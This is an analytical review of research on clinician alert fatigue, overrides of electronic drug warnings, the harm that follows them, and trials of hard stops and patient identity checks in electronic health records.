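People often cite alert fatigue to explain high override rates, but they use the term for at least two processes. In overload, a doctor with a complicated patient and a stream of warnings lacks the time or attention to pick out the one that matters. In desensitization, a doctor responds to a warning at first and then gradually stops noticing it. Fewer irrelevant warnings should relieve overload, but desensitization might call for retiring old warnings or changing how they look.

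Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations, overload and desensitization, using records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners. The data included 326,203 interaction and allergy warnings and 1,266,325 reminders about other care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests. If overload was the cause, clinicians who saw more alerts, more repeats and sicker patients should have accepted a smaller share of their alerts. If desensitization was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a new alert most often early on and less often over time.

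The table gives the main results on overload as rate ratios. A ratio of 0.70 means acceptance was 30% lower, and a range that includes 1 means there may be no difference.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders | Acceptance of drug warnings |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.82) | 1.49 (1.03 to 2.17) |
| One more drug warning per visit | 1.91 (1.39 to 2.64) | 1.39 (0.44 to 4.39) |
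| Share of repeats 5 percentage points higher | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95) | 0.84 (0.68 to 1.03) |
| 100 more visits per year | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.02) | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit, or more repeated reminders, accepted fewer of them, and both results fit the overload explanation well. The number of visits made no difference, so being busy was apparently not enough to cause overrides.

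The results for drug warnings are much weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had almost no room to fall. Clinicians who saw more reminders accepted more drug warnings, and those who saw more drug warnings accepted nearly twice as many reminders, which is the opposite of what overload would cause. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the second finding reflects an unmeasured difference between clinicians, such as having more patients who take many drugs. That is plausible, but unmeasured differences could also have produced the findings that support overload.

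The causation may also be reversed. If a reminder reappears until someone acts on it, a clinician who ignores reminders will see more of them per visit and more repeats. She would then appear overloaded because she ignored reminders, whatever her reason.

Only six new reminders, shown to 46 clinicians, qualified for the smaller test of desensitization, and none was a drug warning. Acceptance of one, a flu vaccine reminder, fell after an early peak, but more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. The other five showed no such pattern. However, the clinics had used the same record system since 2003, so clinicians may have grown used to reminders in general long before these six appeared. I would treat this as a lack of evidence for desensitization rather than good evidence against it.

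Two other studies found that responses do decline. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), 178 doctors received alerts asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial, and their response rate fell by 2.7% per time period over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues cite this as 2.7% per week, but Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives the period as two weeks. Two weeks fits the study's reported final rate, which was between 30% and 40%. From a start of about 50%, the rate would have fallen to about 31% if it declined every two weeks, but below 20% if it declined weekly.

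In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) studied how 418 doctors at UCLA responded to a depression alert across 55,649 visits. Doctors who had seen more than 720 alerts other than drug warnings in the previous 90 days were much less likely to respond than those who had seen fewer than 125 (odds ratio 0.38). Other alerts during the same visit mattered less (odds ratio 0.78 for three or more compared with none).

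This result fits neither explanation neatly. The number of alerts doctors had seen over the previous three months mattered more than the number they faced at once. But the three-month count covered all sorts of alerts, so the doctors weren't necessarily tired of the depression alert itself. After the number of competing alerts per visit doubled in June 2019, the response rate declined over many months. A hospital that checked for harm a few weeks after adding new alerts would have missed most of the effect.

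A third explanation is habit. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that overloaded doctors come to override warnings in response to cues on the screen, with little conscious thought. If so, researchers are wrong to treat an override as the doctor's judgment that the warning was irrelevant.

*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) examined how doctors at a hospital in Singapore responded to an alert about urinary catheters that had been in place too long. Because the alert was new, the researchers could follow 1,152 doctors from their first exposure. The doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts, and they dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds. Their average time on an alert fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

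The researchers gave each doctor a habit score that starts at 0 and changes with every alert. In standard form, the rule is:

*new score = old score + α × (action − old score)*

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if she dealt with it, and α sets how quickly habits form. The published equation omits the minus sign, but without it a score that starts at 0 could never rise. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.40, and sixty raise it to 0.95. Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert and to do so quickly, at every rank from intern to senior specialist.

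The score is a weighted average of the doctor's earlier responses, so it would also predict dismissals by a doctor who had a lasting reason for them. The alert came back every time a doctor opened the patient's record until somebody answered it, about 35 times per patient. A doctor who knew that another team was responsible for the catheter might have dismissed it each time on purpose. The short response times are better evidence of habit, but they are still ambiguous because a doctor can recognize a familiar alert without rereading it.

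*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 55% of doctors admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them and 81% felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts, although 76% found them helpful.

Doctors can keep responding to a warning for years if it is rare and specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Prescribers overrode only 37% of 2,361 warnings, and the share they accepted stayed between 60% and 66% each year from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% when the patient already had such painkillers on record and 4% when the patient did not. This contrast, which was missing from the Alabama allergy data, suggests that prescribers were reading the warnings and thinking about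 the patient.

### No agreed measure of alert fatigue

Hospitals have spent years trying to reduce alert fatigue without a standard way to tell whether they have it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave an operational definition, meaning a stated test for whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. By that measure, a hospital that halved its alerts could report half as much fatigue, even if doctors still ignored the remaining alerts.

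Twelve of the reviews reported the number of alerts, and ten reported override rates. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate, the information needed to tell apart the two doctors in the base-rate example.

Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This is a better measure than the override rate because it counts a doctor who correctly overrides a false warning as responding appropriately. They also suggest comparing different kinds of warning. If doctors override all kinds at a similar rate, fatigue is a likely cause. If doctors inappropriately override only one kind, that warning may be badly worded, and showing fewer warnings might not help.

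Their definition would be hard to apply in a hospital that has shown warnings for 15 years, since nobody measured the baseline. Researchers could measure one when a hospital adds a new warning or hires a doctor, though new doctors may bring habits from their last hospital. The definition would also miss doctors who never paid attention to the warnings. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

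## Expert reviews of overridden warnings

An alert log records that a doctor overrode a warning, but not whether the doctor was right to do so. Researchers therefore read the patients' records for a sample of overrides and judge each one against written criteria, calling it appropriate if it was clinically justified. In some studies, reviewers also check whether the patient had the kind of injury the warning predicted.

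The most detailed of these studies covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between July 2016 and April 2017. Prescribers overrode 88.5% of 24,231 warnings. The researchers reviewed 2,448 overrides of warnings that were common or potentially serious. Two pharmacists judged each override separately, then discussed their disagreements, and a doctor settled any that remained. The criteria included whether the patient had taken the drug before, what reactions the record described, and whether the drug was for a dying patient's comfort. The reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

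### Which overrides were appropriate

The table compares this study with three others by overlapping groups of Boston researchers. Most of the figures come from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

| Share of overrides judged appropriate | Outpatients, 2009–11 | Hospital patients, 2009–12 | Intensive care, 2009–11 | Intensive care, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
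| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 94% | 83.4% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | | |
| Interaction | 12% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| Dose | | | | 43.9% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 39% | 26.4% | 57% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 27% | 87.5% |
| All reviewed overrides | 53% | About 60% | | 81.6% |

In the outpatient study, prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 warnings, and the reviewers examined 600 of the overrides. In the study of hospital patients, prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate warnings.

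Doctors were usually right to override allergy warnings. PSNet's *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* notes that patients had often tolerated the drug. Vague records also cause false warnings. In the 2016–17 study, 99 of the overrides were for acetaminophen, a common painkiller, but only 10 of those patients had a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The others had reacted to a combination, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, and either ingredient could have caused the reaction.

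Warnings about kidney function and age were more often right, at least in the older systems. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of these warnings, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of the overrides appropriate.

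In intensive care, the share of kidney-warning overrides judged appropriate rose from 27% to 87.5%, probably because the warnings changed rather than because doctors' decisions improved. In 2015, the hospital replaced its own software, which it had tuned for years, with a commercial system, and the number of warnings rose about fivefold. Half of the kidney overrides in the later study involved potassium or magnesium warnings, which the old system didn't have and the researchers considered clinically insignificant. Overriding such warnings is appropriate, so adding them raises the share of appropriate overrides.

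The age warnings have the opposite pattern. Prescribers overrode only 2.3% of them in 2016–17, but reviewers judged only 3 of the 21 overrides they examined (14.3%) appropriate. The researchers suggested that doctors heeded these warnings because they were the most specific to the patient.

### How many of the warnings were right

In these four studies, the share of overridden warnings that doctors should have heeded ranged from about 18% in the newer intensive care system to 47% in the outpatient clinics. In the three older systems, the share was between 73% and 98% for warnings about kidney function and between 43% and 74% for warnings about age.

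A warning can also be correct when overriding it is appropriate. The software may accurately warn that two drugs interact, yet the doctor may reasonably give both and test the patient's blood. In one study of a hospital's kidney warnings, from May 2017 to April 2018, reviewers therefore judged the warning and the override separately. They examined 300 warnings to change the dose and 300 to avoid the drug.

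| | Change the dose | Avoid the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the year | 37,100 | 5,095 |
| Share overridden | 100% | 100% |
| Warning was right for the patient | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Override was appropriate | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| Override was inappropriate | 9.5% | 23.5% |

If these rates held all year, about 6,100 of the 42,195 warnings were right, and doctors should have acted on about 4,700 of those. In the other 1,400 or so cases, the doctor had good reason to continue.

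The reviewers found five injuries among the 600 cases. Four followed inappropriate overrides, a rate of about 4 per 100, compared with 1 in about 500 appropriate overrides. Five injuries are too few for a precise rate, but this is the most direct evidence of what happens when doctors ignore a correct warning.

The 90.5% doesn't show that the doctors had good judgment. They overrode every warning, so a doctor who never read one would have had the same score. Like the override rate in the previous section's example, the share of overrides judged appropriate can't by itself distinguish a careful doctor from one who ignored the warnings. Reviewers would also need to check how doctors responded when the warning was right.

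### Injuries after an override

In the 2016–17 intensive care study, patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. One reviewer summarized what happened next, and two others, who didn't know whether the override had been appropriate, judged whether the drug had injured the patient. They found 56 injuries and called four "definite", meaning nothing else could have caused them. The other 52 had another possible cause, such as confusion that could have come from the illness instead of the drug. The researchers called these "potential" ADEs because the cause was uncertain, even though the patients had been harmed.

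The table gives the number of definite and possible injuries per 100 overrides.

| Warning | After appropriate overrides | After inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |
| Published overall rate | 2.74 | 16.5 |

The study's main conclusion, that injuries were about six times as likely after inappropriate overrides, is based on the overall rates of 2.74 and 16.5. But these are exactly the simple averages of the five rates above them, so the 21 overrides of warnings about older patients count as much as some 1,800 overrides of interaction warnings. Over all 1,636 cases, the rate was 3.4 per 100.

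The direction of the result is still convincing, because injuries were more common after inappropriate overrides for every kind of warning. The size of the effect is much less certain. Reviewers judged only about 38 kidney overrides inappropriate, so the rate of 30.8 must be based on only a few injuries. The published odds ratio is 6.14, with a range of 4.63 to 7.71. That range is too narrow, because a study with only 56 injuries should give one at least as wide as 3.6 to 10.4.

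Of the 56 injuries the researchers counted, 36 were QT intervals above 500 milliseconds, a change on a heart tracing that the patient may never have felt. The QT interval measures how long the heart takes to recover electrically after each beat, and a long one raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm.

One patient who died already had a QT interval of 535 milliseconds on arrival. A doctor overrode a warning about giving trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, with an HIV drug the patient took at home. The patient, who was also receiving quetiapine for agitation, then had a cardiac arrest. The reviewers called this a possible ADE because the patient had been at risk before anyone ordered the trazodone.

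Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 more days in intensive care. The overrides may not have caused the longer stays, because patients who stay longer receive more drugs, which gives doctors more chances to override a warning. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and an organ failure score, but these don't fully measure how sick a patient was.

Other studies found fewer injuries. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined intensive care warnings about doses above the usual maximum. Doctors overrode 93% of them, most often for insulin, according to PSNet's summary. Reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. Adverse drug events followed 1.3 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 of every 100 inappropriate ones.

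In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found no adverse drug events after 43 overrides of warnings about drug pairs that the database lists as contraindicated. With so few overrides, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

According to PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care unit* (2017), the earlier intensive care study covered more than 47,000 overridden warnings and found seven adverse drug events. Members of the same team later described the study's sample as small, so they had probably read the records for only a fraction of the overrides, and the rest may have led to more adverse drug events.

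Few researchers have looked for harm. In their 2025 review of interaction warnings, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of 44 studies assessed what happened to patients. PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) says that warnings may help doctors follow recommended treatments but have yet to improve clinical outcomes.

### An estimate for the whole United States

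Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events*, estimated the harm from inappropriate overrides in all American hospitals in 2014. They scaled up from 1.6 million drug orders for 40,990 adults at Brigham and Women's Hospital and took their other inputs from published research. The right-hand column shows what their totals imply at each step.

| Step | National estimate | Implied rate |
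|---|---|---|
| Adult hospital stays | 29.7 million | |
| Drug orders | 1.07 billion | 36 per stay |
| Warnings | 78.8 million | 7 per 100 orders |
| Inappropriate overrides | 5.5 million | 7 per 100 warnings |
| ADEs | 196,600 | 3.6 per 100 inappropriate overrides |
| Cost of treating them | $871 million to $1.8 billion | About $4,400 to $9,200 each |

The 196,600 injuries equal about one in every 150 hospital stays. Slight and colleagues say they used cautious cost estimates and left out lawsuits and the patients' own losses. Their count of 5.5 million inappropriate overrides is also low compared with the Boston results. In the study of hospital patients, doctors overrode 73.3% of the three main kinds of warning, and about 40% of all reviewed overrides were inappropriate. At those rates, 78.8 million warnings would lead to about 23 million inappropriate overrides.

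The injury rate is just as uncertain. At the high-dose study's rate of 5.0 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, 5.5 million such overrides would lead to 275,000 injuries. The intensive care rate of 16.5 per 100 would put the total at more than 900,000, but intensive care patients are unusually fragile, and almost all their injuries were only possibly due to the drug. Some injuries would also have happened if the doctor had heeded the warning. In the high-dose study, the injury rate after appropriate overrides was about a quarter of the rate after inappropriate ones.

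Extrapolating from one hospital to the whole country adds another problem, because the number of warnings depends heavily on the software. The estimate is best treated as evidence that the national toll could plausibly be in the hundreds of thousands, rather than a measurement.

Slight and colleagues also estimated that clinicians spent 175,000 hours a year responding to warnings, or eight seconds per warning. They put the cost of that time at $16.9 million, which is 2% or less of the estimated cost of the injuries. On these figures, the time saved by removing useless warnings is worth comparatively little, and the main reason to remove them is to make doctors more likely to notice the useful ones.

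### Two verdicts on the same warnings

All of these results depend on the reviewers' criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reports that reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 interaction overrides in primary care to be appropriate. In the outpatient study, the figure for interaction warnings was 12%. The two studies almost certainly drew on the same set of warnings, since both cover 2009 to 2011 and both report that doctors overrode 60.2% of about 24,900 interaction warnings.

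Slight and colleagues chose the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, which should have made the 2013 result worse. Unless the 12% is a mistake in the later review's table, different criteria must explain much of the gap. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread across the studies they reviewed, where the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%.

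In the 2013 study, a panel first sorted the overrides largely by drug pair, classing a pair as inappropriate if the combination raised the risk of certain serious effects. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 45 risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, for example from combining sildenafil (Viagra) with nitroglycerin, and 34 risked serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction that some antidepressants can cause when combined with other drugs. Sorting by drug pair is consistent, but an override can be classed as inappropriate even if it made sense for the particular patient.

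Doctors and reviewers can also disagree completely about one type of warning. In another intensive care study, some doctors chose "inaccurate warning" from a menu as their reason for overriding a warning. Reviewers considered 40 of 48 such overrides of allergy warnings appropriate, but none of the 15 such overrides of drug interaction warnings. The doctors may have been wrong all 15 times, or may have had a different idea of how much risk makes a warning accurate.

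### Promises to monitor

The safety of overriding a correct warning can depend on what the doctor does next. In a primary care study by Slight and colleagues, doctors had chosen "will monitor as recommended" for 121 of the overrides that passed the panel's first screening. The researchers looked for the relevant test within a set period, such as two weeks for the heart drug digoxin or three days for methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system. They found it in only 43 cases (35.5%).

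Doctors who promised to adjust the dose did better, with 21 of 35 following through. When doctors wrote that the patient already tolerated the combination, the records supported them in 63 of 78 cases. (The paper's summary says there was no evidence to confirm these claims, but that applies to only the other 15.)

Overall, doctors carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 cases that passed the first screening. If an override counts as appropriate only when the doctor also follows through, the share of appropriate overrides falls from 68.2% to 43%. Some patients may have had tests elsewhere that the records did not show, but the gap is large enough that a hospital should not treat "will monitor" as a safeguard. As a remedy, the intensive care researchers proposed that the software order the blood test when a doctor chooses that reason.

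Staff in intensive care monitor patients continuously, so the same override may be safer there than in a clinic. But even there, fewer than half of the 41 orders that triggered dose warnings included written instructions for nurses on when to withhold the drug, for instance if the patient's blood pressure fell too low.

### How far to trust the reviewers

Reviewers usually agree with each other. In the studies that reported kappa, a measure of agreement, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. But two pharmacists who apply the same written rules will tend to agree even if the rules are poor.

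Some of the kappas are also hard to interpret. The two pharmacists in the 2016–17 study agreed on 92.1% of overrides, and the reported kappa was 0.89. But when about 82% of overrides are appropriate, two reviewers making yes-or-no judgments would agree about 70% of the time by chance, so 92.1% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.74. The reported kappa may instead measure agreement on which criterion applied. In the 2013 study, the kappa of 0.84 measures agreement on whether doctors did what they had promised, not on whether the overrides were appropriate.

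Hindsight can also bias reviewers, who may judge an override more harshly after reading that the patient's heart stopped. The intensive care researchers hid the appropriateness ratings from the people who judged harm, but they don't describe hiding the outcomes from the people who judged appropriateness. If those reviewers knew about the injuries, the link between inappropriate overrides and harm could be partly circular. Written criteria reduce this risk but don't remove it. Reviewers also see only what is in the record, so they may miss a good reason that the doctor never wrote down.

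An order can still be stopped after a doctor overrides a warning. In the 2016–17 study, the patient never received the drug after a third of the overrides. A pharmacist may have questioned the order, the doctor may have changed her mind, or the patient may no longer have needed the drug. The study doesn't separate these explanations, so it can't show how many dangerous orders pharmacists stopped. The researchers looked for injuries only in patients who received the drug, so their rates cover only orders that got past any later checks.

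*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many doctors who canceled an order after a warning soon entered it again. The researchers therefore counted a warning as overridden if the same prescription was re-entered within 48 hours, whereas a simple log would have recorded the cancellation as a success.

Most of these reviews also ignore the warnings that doctors accepted, although following a wrong warning can hurt a patient too. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, published in October 2025, reports that in 43% of responses, the doctor removed the painkiller that had triggered the warning and ordered nothing in its place. In about 15%, the doctor ordered a different type of painkiller, such as an opioid. The researchers think that many of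 these patients would have received an opioid anyway, because it was often part of the same preset group of orders. They did not have experts judge the responses, and they did not find out whether patients were left in pain or avoided a stomach bleed.

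## Trials of warnings, forced stops and identity checks

Injuries were more common when doctors had wrongly overridden a warning, but that doesn't prove warnings prevent injuries. The best test is to compare doctors who get a warning with similar doctors who don't, preferably assigned at random.

### Two reviews with different answers

In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched for studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 that compared care with drug interaction warnings to similar care without them. They found only eight, seven of them randomized, with 43,413 patients in total.

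| Outcome | Odds ratio with warnings | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors changed their prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| The interaction caused an adverse event | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| The patient died | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

If doctors would have changed 20% of the risky orders anyway, an odds ratio of 2.08 would raise that to about 34%. But the range for this ratio starts close to 1, so the true effect could be negligible. The result for adverse events is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a moderate harm.

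Deaths were rare, at 0.14% with warnings and 0.07% without. If the two groups were the same size and every study counted deaths, that would be about 30 deaths with warnings and 15 without. The difference could be due to chance, and it would be surprising if warnings doubled the death rate, but there is no sign of a benefit. In one study, patients in the warning group went home three hours sooner, a difference that Holbrook and colleagues say may be irrelevant. They also consider the time clinicians spend on warnings an important burden.

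Drug interactions seldom injure anyone, so a trial needs many patients to show that warnings prevent injuries. *Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024) examined 1,186 admissions to three Australian hospitals that had no interaction warnings. Patients received at least one potentially interacting pair of drugs in 70.1% of admissions. An expert panel found harm in only 11 patients (0.9%), despite 15,860 potential interactions. At that rate, a trial would need about 5,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of harm. To detect a 14% reduction, which is Holbrook's best estimate, it would need about 80,000 in each group, and more if it assigned whole wards instead of individual patients.

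The other review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), is much more favorable. It covered 69 studies of all kinds of prescribing alerts, and 58 of them (84%) reported better prescribing.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the two reviews counted. Bell's 84% refers to prescribing, and Holbrook and colleagues also found that warnings changed prescribing. Bell and colleagues included alerts about doses, laboratory results and allergies, as well as formulary alerts, which steer doctors toward the drugs a hospital prefers. They could isolate the effect of interaction warnings in only 10 studies. Prescribing improved in 5 of those, compared with 9 of 11 studies of laboratory alerts and 6 of 7 studies of dose-range alerts.

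Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 before-and-after studies of alerts (89%), but in only 8 of the 13 randomized trials (62%). Only 12 of the before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes, and a hospital that introduces an alert may also be trying to fix the same problem in other ways. Counting favorable studies also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. Studies that found no improvement may never have been published.

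Eleven of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes (the review's summary says ten). Seven of them, including two randomized studies, found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. In another study, surgical infections rose after an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery, though the researchers said the rate stayed within acceptable limits. Bell and colleagues conclude that better prescribing seems to benefit patients, but caution that this can't be assumed. The caution is better supported, since the other 58 studies did not measure patient outcomes.

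The same gap exists outside hospitals. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a review of primary and long-term care, lists only five studies whose main outcome was harm or the risk of harm.

### A warning that doctors could hardly override

Bell and colleagues count eight randomized trials as improving prescribing, but one of them ended early because the alert had delayed patients' treatment. Brian Strom and colleagues ran that trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals from August 2006 and published it in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe what happened.

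The alert concerned combining the blood thinner warfarin with Septra (also sold as Bactrim), the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who ordered the two together, but some doctors kept ordering both.

The new alert blocked the second order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. It was nearly a hard stop, because the doctor could get around it only by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. Doctors gave that reason for only seven alerts. In the control group, the pharmacist phoned as before, and the researchers counted the orders that would have set off the alert.

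| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and nurse practitioners assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Those whose orders met the alert's conditions | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts shown, or that would have been shown | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (13.5%) |

Strom and Schinnar say that doctors who got the alert were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure refers to the odds. These doctors reordered it about half as often as doctors who didn't get the alert (43% compared with 86.5%). This is still a large effect for a drug warning, although it was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

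The ten-minute limit makes the result hard to interpret. A doctor who got the drug by phoning the pharmacy, or who gave up on a drug the patient needed, could count as having heeded the alert. Repeated attempts to place a blocked order may explain why 52 patients accounted for 194 alerts.

The researchers checked monthly for unintended effects and found four. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin one and three days late. The records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients came to harm. The university's ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial after about six months. Before the trial began, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding the alert from the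 control group was ethical.

Four delays among 52 patients is about 1 in 13, which is high for a safety measure. The comparison with the control group is less clear because the researchers looked for delays that the alert had probably or definitely caused, which would have excluded delays that followed a pharmacist's call.

The benefit is also unknown. If doctors had responded to the 194 alerts as the control group did, they would have left out the drug about 26 times instead of 111. The stop therefore produced about 85 more of the responses the researchers wanted, but it also caused four delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many patients would otherwise have bled, and Strom and Schinnar say nobody had reviewed the records to find out.

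The trial doesn't show that all hard stops are dangerous. Nobody needs 38½ tablets of Septra at once, so blocking that order would not have harmed the patient. But some patients urgently need both warfarin and the antibiotic, and the software couldn't identify them. A hard stop prevents a doctor from overriding a warning, whether the doctor is making a mistake or acting on information the software doesn't have.

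After the trial, the two hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. The calls had far less effect on orders, but a pharmacist can ask why the patient needs both drugs.

### Orders that doctors cancel and enter again

Trials of other safeguards have counted a much more common event, using the retract-and-reorder measure. This measure uses a hospital's computer logs to count orders that a clinician places, cancels within ten minutes, and then places for a different patient within the next ten minutes. For example, a doctor who orders heparin for Mr. Adams, cancels it three minutes later, and then orders it for Mr. Brown probably had the wrong record open and caught her own mistake.

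Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) tested the measure at a New York health system in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*. They telephoned clinicians soon after the software flagged an event and confirmed that 170 of 223 events (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. A false alarm can occur when, for example, a doctor cancels a duplicate order and then happens to order the same thing for her next patient.

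Using the measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives a rate of 58 per 100,000 orders and reports that one in six clinicians had placed such an order. Voluntary reports had suggested an average of nine such orders a year per hospital.

In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other errors. Clinicians at their health system placed 21.4 million orders of all kinds in 2018 and canceled 385,965 of them within half an hour, more than 1,000 a day. They replaced 81,506 of the canceled drug orders with altered orders for the same patients, including 20,153 with a different dose and 12,353 with a different frequency.

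Some changes did not correct errors. A doctor may have seen a new test result, or the pharmacy may have lacked the strength first ordered. In a preliminary check, interviews confirmed that 130 of 151 changes in frequency (86%) corrected errors. If even half of the 81,506 changes did so, prescribers at this one health system caught more than 40,000 of their own errors in a year. A pharmacist's log would contain few of these errors, because the doctor had usually corrected the order before anyone else acted on it.

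When Adelman's team interviewed clinicians about wrong-patient orders they had just corrected, 80.6% of the errors had followed an interruption. Typically, a doctor opened a second record to deal with a question and then forgot to go back to the first. Only 10.6% came from clicking a neighboring name, although the usual explanation, which Koppel's doctors had also given, was that lists put similar names next to each other. As with Koppel's survey, these shares apply only to errors the doctor noticed.

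The measure has the same weakness in trials. Suppose doctors place 100 wrong-patient orders and quickly cancel 80 of them, leaving 20. If a new screen makes them less watchful and they cancel only 60, the measure will show a 25% improvement even though the number of uncancelled orders has doubled to 40. Spector and colleagues argue that near misses have the same causes as errors that hurt patients and are up to 100 times as common, which makes large trials possible. That is a good reason to use the measure, provided the change being tested doesn't affect how often doctors notice their mistakes.

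### Asking doctors to confirm the patient

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues used the measure in a randomized trial of two identity checks. The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions, in which a clinician places one or more orders for a single patient. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. A second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the screen would open. The third group had no check.

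The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, range 0.72 to 0.98), and typing reduced them by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, range 0.50 to 0.71). A doctor can click a button out of habit without reading the name, but she has to look for the initials to type them. The checks might have made doctors less likely to look at the name afterward, which would exaggerate both results. But both checks came before the order, when they could still prevent the error, so at least part of the reduction is probably real.

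A Bronx hospital system later required clinicians in its emergency department to type the patient's initials and year of birth. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports 35% fewer events over eight weeks. The study had no control group, but its result is close to the trial's.

US government guidance in 2016 recommended allowing doctors to open only one record at a time, which seems an obvious remedy if interruptions cause most of these errors. Adelman and other researchers tested this in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019). They randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians at a large New York health system to work with one open record or up to four, over 4.5 million ordering sessions.

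| Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000 | One record | Up to four records | Odds ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20) |
| Hospital wards | 185.6 | 185.1 | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.11) |
| Outpatient clinics | 7.9 | 8.2 | 0.94 (0.70 to 1.28) |
| All settings | 90.7 | 88.0 | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.20) |

The limit made no measurable difference. The researchers warned that clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66.2% of sessions, so the groups often worked the same way. The emergency department is a better test because clinicians there had more than one record open in about two-thirds of sessions when allowed to. The limit didn't reduce errors there either, though the range of plausible results includes a modest effect in either direction.

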